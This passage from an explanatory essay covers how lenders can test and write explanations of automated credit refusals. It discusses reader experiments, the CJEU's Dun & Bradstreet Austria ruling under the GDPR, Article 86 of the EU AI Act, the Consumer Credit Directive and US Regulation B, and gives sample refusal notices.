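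Readers can notice an error only if they have something to compare the explanation with, and many will not check. In the German experiment, even the sentence about "the applicable regulations" made decisions seem fairer, although it contained no information about the case. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* also cites a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to see how well the system performed.

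More trust is therefore good only if the system deserves it. In the last part of the house-price experiment, participants could let the AI estimate a price or do it themselves, and accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group. That was mostly sensible, because people's own estimates tended to be worse. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether the interval group would have stopped relying on an inaccurate AI. The difference between the groups also disappeared when three of the ten facts about a house were hidden, because every group then usually chose the AI.

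### Testing an explanation before use

A lender can test its letter in an afternoon online, with a simplified version of these experiments.

1. **Recruit the intended readers.** Hase and Bansal's students and the house-price participants, nearly all of whom had degrees, may understand more than the average borrower. Test caseworkers separately, because they have different information and a different task.
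2. **Assign them to groups at random.** One group gets the applicant's file, the decision and the explanation. The control group gets the same file and decision without the explanation. A third group can get an empty reason, such as "we applied our lending rules", to show how much of any effect comes from the content.
3. **Ask for predictions about altered files.** Include equal numbers of approvals and refusals, and leave out any change that the letter itself mentions.
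4. **Include a decision that is wrong.** Ask readers whether they would accept it, and ask the same about a correct decision.
5. **Ask about fairness and satisfaction last,** and report the answers separately from the test results.

For the letter to the applicant, who pays 920 a month towards her debts from an income of 2,000, the altered files could be:

| Change to her file | Score | Right prediction | Mistake that the question detects |
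|---|---|---|---|
| Her debt payments fall to 840 | 70 | Refuse | Thinking that any reduction is enough |
| The missed payment turns out not to be hers | 25 | Approve | Thinking that each reason was enough for a refusal |
| She has been in her job for two years | 60 | Refuse | Thinking that her new job decided the case |
| Her income rises to 2,500 in the same job | 30 | Approve | Thinking that only lower payments would help |

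Somebody who predicts a refusal every time gets two of the four questions right, so the letter's readers have to score higher than that and higher than the control group. The results for each question are more useful than the total. If many readers get the second question wrong, the lender should add to the letter that neither fact alone would have led to a refusal.

For the wrong decision, the lender could attach a bank statement showing that the applicant made the payment on time. Suppose 80% of the control group accept the correct refusal and 50% accept the wrong one, while 90% and 70% of readers given the explanation do. The explanation has increased acceptance of both refusals, but it has made readers worse at telling the correct one from the wrong one, because the difference has shrunk from 30 points to 20. A lender that tested only the correct refusal would count the explanation as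 a success.

The number of readers needed depends on how small an improvement the lender wants to detect. If half of the control group answer a question correctly and the lender expects 70% to do so with the letter, it needs about 95 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it expects only 60%, it needs nearly 400 per group. The lender should choose the number of readers and the standard for success before seeing any results.

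Language models cost less than people but can't replace them in this test. Domnich trained several to imitate the participants' ratings, and the best ones chose the correct rating (low, medium or high) about 85% of the time. Such models could help weed out drafts people would dislike, but this result doesn't show whether people would understand the remaining drafts. For prediction tests, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can answer without using the explanation. If a model can work out the lender's decision from the file alone, its correct answers can't be used to judge the letter.

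If the letter fails, the lender should test the revised version on new people, because the first readers have already seen the questions and may have worked out the rule.

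## Writing the explanation the law requires

A refusal letter that readers understand can still fall short of the law. The applicant's new job did not affect the refusal, so few readers would notice if the letter left it out. But under European data protection law, she can insist on knowing that the lender used it. An American lender only has to give its principal reasons, and would do better to leave the job out.

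### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The leading European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

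CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had already sent her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company sent nothing further, yet the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court hearing her case asked the CJEU what the company had to provide.

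The Vienna court also doubted that the explanation was true. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. If the court's doubt was justified, the explanation was unfaithful because it described a different result from the one the operator had acted on.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK should receive: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to send a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

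### What the CJEU decided

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a specific result. It based this reading partly on translations of the GDPR, which use a word for procedure in Czech and a word for principles in Polish where the English text has "logic". It also relied on the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people give their view of a decision and contest it.

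Before this, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, since the word appears only in its preamble. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required companies to disclose only the weight each factor has across all cases, and that an Austrian court took a similar view. Those rulings are hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, in which the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. A lender that sent the applicant its points table without telling her which lines applied to her would have explained only the mechanism.

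The CJEU ruled that a company can't meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This clearly excludes a printout of a neural network's arithmetic. The five-step trace of the loan decision is a closer case, since most people could follow it. The court did not forbid companies to include a formula or a trace alongside a clearer explanation. It also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

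The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". Those words are not in the corresponding paragraph of the English judgment, and the press release isn't binding. The addition makes little difference, though, because a company that has to explain the procedure it applied to someone's data already has to explain how it used the data.

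The CJEU was more favourable to counterfactuals. It ruled that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, calls this a good method and cites Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's proposal. (The title is a machine translation and means that the company need not disclose its algorithm.) The CJEU only allowed the Vienna court to reach that conclusion about profiling of this kind, and did not approve counterfactuals in general. Giving a single counterfactual would also be risky, because if it covered only the loan applicant's debts, it would not tell her that the lender had used her payment record and her time in her job.

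The Vienna court had asked whether people must learn how much each variable influenced their rating, and the CJEU answered with its general standard, without ruling on importance scores as such. But the judges were not satisfied with "equal weighting", which is a simple importance explanation. If the actual assessment differed from the equally weighted one, the company has to explain the procedure that produced the actual result. A lender that sends importance scores should therefore make sure they describe the calculation behind the decision.

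A separate part of Article 15 gives people access to the data themselves, which lets them check whether the data are correct. The CJEU indicated that CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile that the operator had received. The applicant can therefore ask for the recorded missed payment and her 70 points, as well as an explanation of what the lender did with them.

These requirements apply to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Since the SCHUFA ruling, that includes a credit score that a lender relies on heavily. If an employee actually weighs other facts before deciding, the applicant may have to rely on other rules.

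### What a company can keep secret

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the interests have to be weighed case by case and the result may not be a refusal to provide any information.

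The invented lender might, for example, show a court its points table. The court could let the lender withhold the exact points but require it to tell the applicant which three conditions it counts and which two led to her refusal.

This arrangement partly answers the Vienna court's worry that any company can send a false explanation if people can't check it. The applicant can't recalculate her score without the table, but an authority that has the table and the log can rerun the decision for her. Somebody still has to pursue the case, though. CK was still trying to enforce the 2019 ruling when the CJEU gave its judgment more than five years later, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract.

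### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a company or public body bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing creditworthiness. The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

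Unlike the GDPR right, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It also covers the decision itself, so if a lender's employee had weighed other facts, the explanation would have to include those that mattered. The phrase "main elements" suggests highlighting the core elements, while describing the system's role is part of reproducing the steps.

A points table that people wrote by hand may not count as an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. If software fitted the points to past loans, the Act is more likely to cover the table.

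It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an online copy of the provision, gives its start date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not amend or postpone Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date stayed the same, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated text of the timetable, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. On a literal reading, the right therefore took effect in August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the part that the Omnibus postponed.

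The transitional rule supports the later date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date falls within the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This applies to every credit-scoring system in use today. Article 86 therefore probably has little practical effect on lenders before December 2027, and a lender that keeps its old software unchanged could avoid it for longer. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

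Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to an explanation. That conclusion may be slightly too broad, since Article 86 could still apply to anything the directive doesn't cover. For an ordinary consumer loan, however, the directive is the more important rule. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. It requires the lender to give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. This duty applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision.

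Outside credit, Article 86 could matter more. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. A contribution published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, because the GDPR right overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems. CDBF thinks that courts may use the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling to interpret Article 86, in which case a company that meets the GDPR standard would have most of what it needs to comply.

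### Principal reasons under American law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must either give the specific principal reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. It isn't enough to write that she failed to reach the minimum score or didn't meet internal standards.

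The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the reasons to be faithful, meaning that they must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be a sufficient reason if that factor mattered. The lender therefore has to highlight the core elements but doesn't have to reproduce the steps or give a counterfactual.

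The commentary accepts several methods for selecting the reasons, which differ in the baseline they use. One compares the applicant's result on each factor with the average for all applicants. If the scoring table gives no points for combinations of factors, this is the same calculation as Shapley values measured from the average applicant. Another method compares her with applicants who only just passed.

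These methods can give different reasons for refusing the loan. When she is compared with the average applicant, her missed payment ranks first, her debts second and her new job third. The applicants who pass most narrowly have 30 points, from a missed payment and a new job. She has both too, so a lender that compared her only with them would give her debts as the sole reason. The commentary doesn't allow a lender to leave out a principal reason, so the lender should check its selection by running the table again without each fact in turn. That check shows that the missed payment belongs on the list and the new job doesn't, although a lender that copied the ranking would include the job.

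The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency now responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 about applying these rules to complex algorithms. Like the CJEU, it rejected complexity as an excuse. It also warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if it doesn't describe what happened. The agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of a circular before citing it. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies even if a circular has been withdrawn.

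### A refusal notice for the loan

The European notice below assumes that the applicant applied in October, missed a payment in June and started her job in January. The GDPR doesn't require a lender to put the whole explanation in every refusal letter, because people get it by asking. If the letter already includes it, the applicant doesn't have to ask and the lender doesn't have to write again.

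| Sentence in the European notice | Kind of explanation | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| "We refused your loan application. Our software made this decision, and no employee changed it." | Reproducing the steps | The system's role (AI Act) and the existence of an automated decision (GDPR) |
| "The main reasons were your missed payment in June and your debt payments, which are above 40% of your income." | Core elements | The main elements of the decision (AI Act) |
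| "Together they were enough for a refusal, but neither was enough alone." | Core elements, as a sufficient set | The effects of the processing on the decision (Consumer Credit Directive) |
| "We would have approved the loan without the missed payment, or with debt payments of 800 a month or less." | Counterfactual | How different data would have changed the result (GDPR) |
| "We used your payment record for the last 12 months, your debt payments of 920 a month, your income of 2,000 a month and the date you started your job, in January." | Reproducing the steps | Which data the lender used (GDPR) |
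| "We add risk points for a recent missed payment, for debt payments above 40% of income and for under a year in a job, and more points if the first two occur together." | Reproducing the steps | The procedure and principles (GDPR) |
| "You had 70 points, and we refuse at 40 or more." | Reproducing the steps | The score and the result (GDPR) |
| "If you had been in your job for longer, we would still have refused." | Counterfactual | The effect of the remaining fact (GDPR) |
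| "This decision affects only this application." | None | The consequences of the processing (GDPR) |
| "If any of these facts is wrong, tell us and we will correct it and decide again. You can also give us your view, contest the decision and ask for an employee to review it." | None | The rights to correct data and contest the decision (GDPR), and to a review (Consumer Credit Directive) |

The reasons come first because most applicants will look for them. The calculation follows in three sentences that a reader can compare with the reasons. Putting the score next to the threshold also guards against the contradiction in CK's case, since a customer refused despite a good score would see at once that something was wrong.

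The sixth sentence lists the conditions but not the points for each. If the explanation needed the threshold and the lender wanted to withhold that too, the lender would have to be ready to show the information to the authority or a court and let them decide, rather than simply delete the figure.

An American notice can be much shorter. This version assumes that the payment record came from a credit bureau, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies.

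| Sentence in the American notice | Kind of explanation | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| "We refused your loan application." | None | Notice of the decision (Regulation B) |
| "The principal reasons were a missed payment in June and debt payments that are too high in relation to your income." | Core elements | The principal reasons (Regulation B) |
| "Your payment record came from [the credit bureau's name, address and telephone number], which did not make this decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it." | Reproducing the steps, but only the source of one input | The source of the report (Fair Credit Reporting Act) |
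| "You can get a free copy of your report from the bureau within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete." | None | The right to find and correct errors (Fair Credit Reporting Act) |

The lender must add to the notice its name and address, the name of the agency that supervises it, and a standard statement that federal law prohibits credit discrimination. If the lender's points total counts as a credit score under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the notice must also include the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that affected the score.

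An American lender would be sensible to add the European sentence about the two reasons working together, and a European lender could usefully copy the American sentence on which record the applicant can check for an error about the missed payment.

### Whether the applicant needs a justification instead

Neither notice explains why debt payments above 40% of income count against people. Górski would consider this a serious omission. He argues that a right to an explanation should include a legal justification, and that companies that send only technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which they comply on paper but customers learn nothing they can use.

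Górski cites earlier research in which lawyers were shown a text with highlighting on the passages that had most influenced an AI system, and were unsure how to interpret it. Tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally worked with. Górski doesn't think more disclosure would help, since even the source code and all the weights would not give a borrower anything to act on.

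He also compares the lender with a judge who consults an expert witness. Polish judges are not bound by an expert's opinion. They rarely depart from it, but they can't justify a ruling merely by noting that an expert has decided the matter. He argues that a bank likewise shouldn't be able to justify a refusal merely by pointing to a score. The Consumer Credit Directive provides a standard for the argument the bank should give instead. It requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan.

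Górski is right about raw technical output, and the CJEU agrees that a formula is not enough. But the words "actually applied" in its judgment are a good reason not to replace the explanation with a justification, because a company can argue well for a rule it didn't follow. Equal weighting of the data might have been a defensible policy, but CK would still not have known why the operator refused her. Similarly, defending the 40% limit does not help the loan applicant if the lender has recorded somebody else's missed payment as hers.

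Despite his title, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski wants the right to cover technical explanations as well as justification. He quotes the official European guidelines on automated decisions, which combine the two. Under the guidelines, companies should explain their procedure by stating which categories of data they use, how they build a profile of the person and how they use it in the decision. They should also provide justification by stating why the data are pertinent and why the profile is relevant.

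The lender could meet those last requests with one more sentence: "We count debt payments above 40% of income because borrowers above that level have fallen behind more often on our past loans." This justification rests on a factual claim, so the lender should include it only if its records support it. It should come after the reasons for the refusal, so that an applicant who wants to dispute the missed payment doesn't have to read a defence of the rule first.
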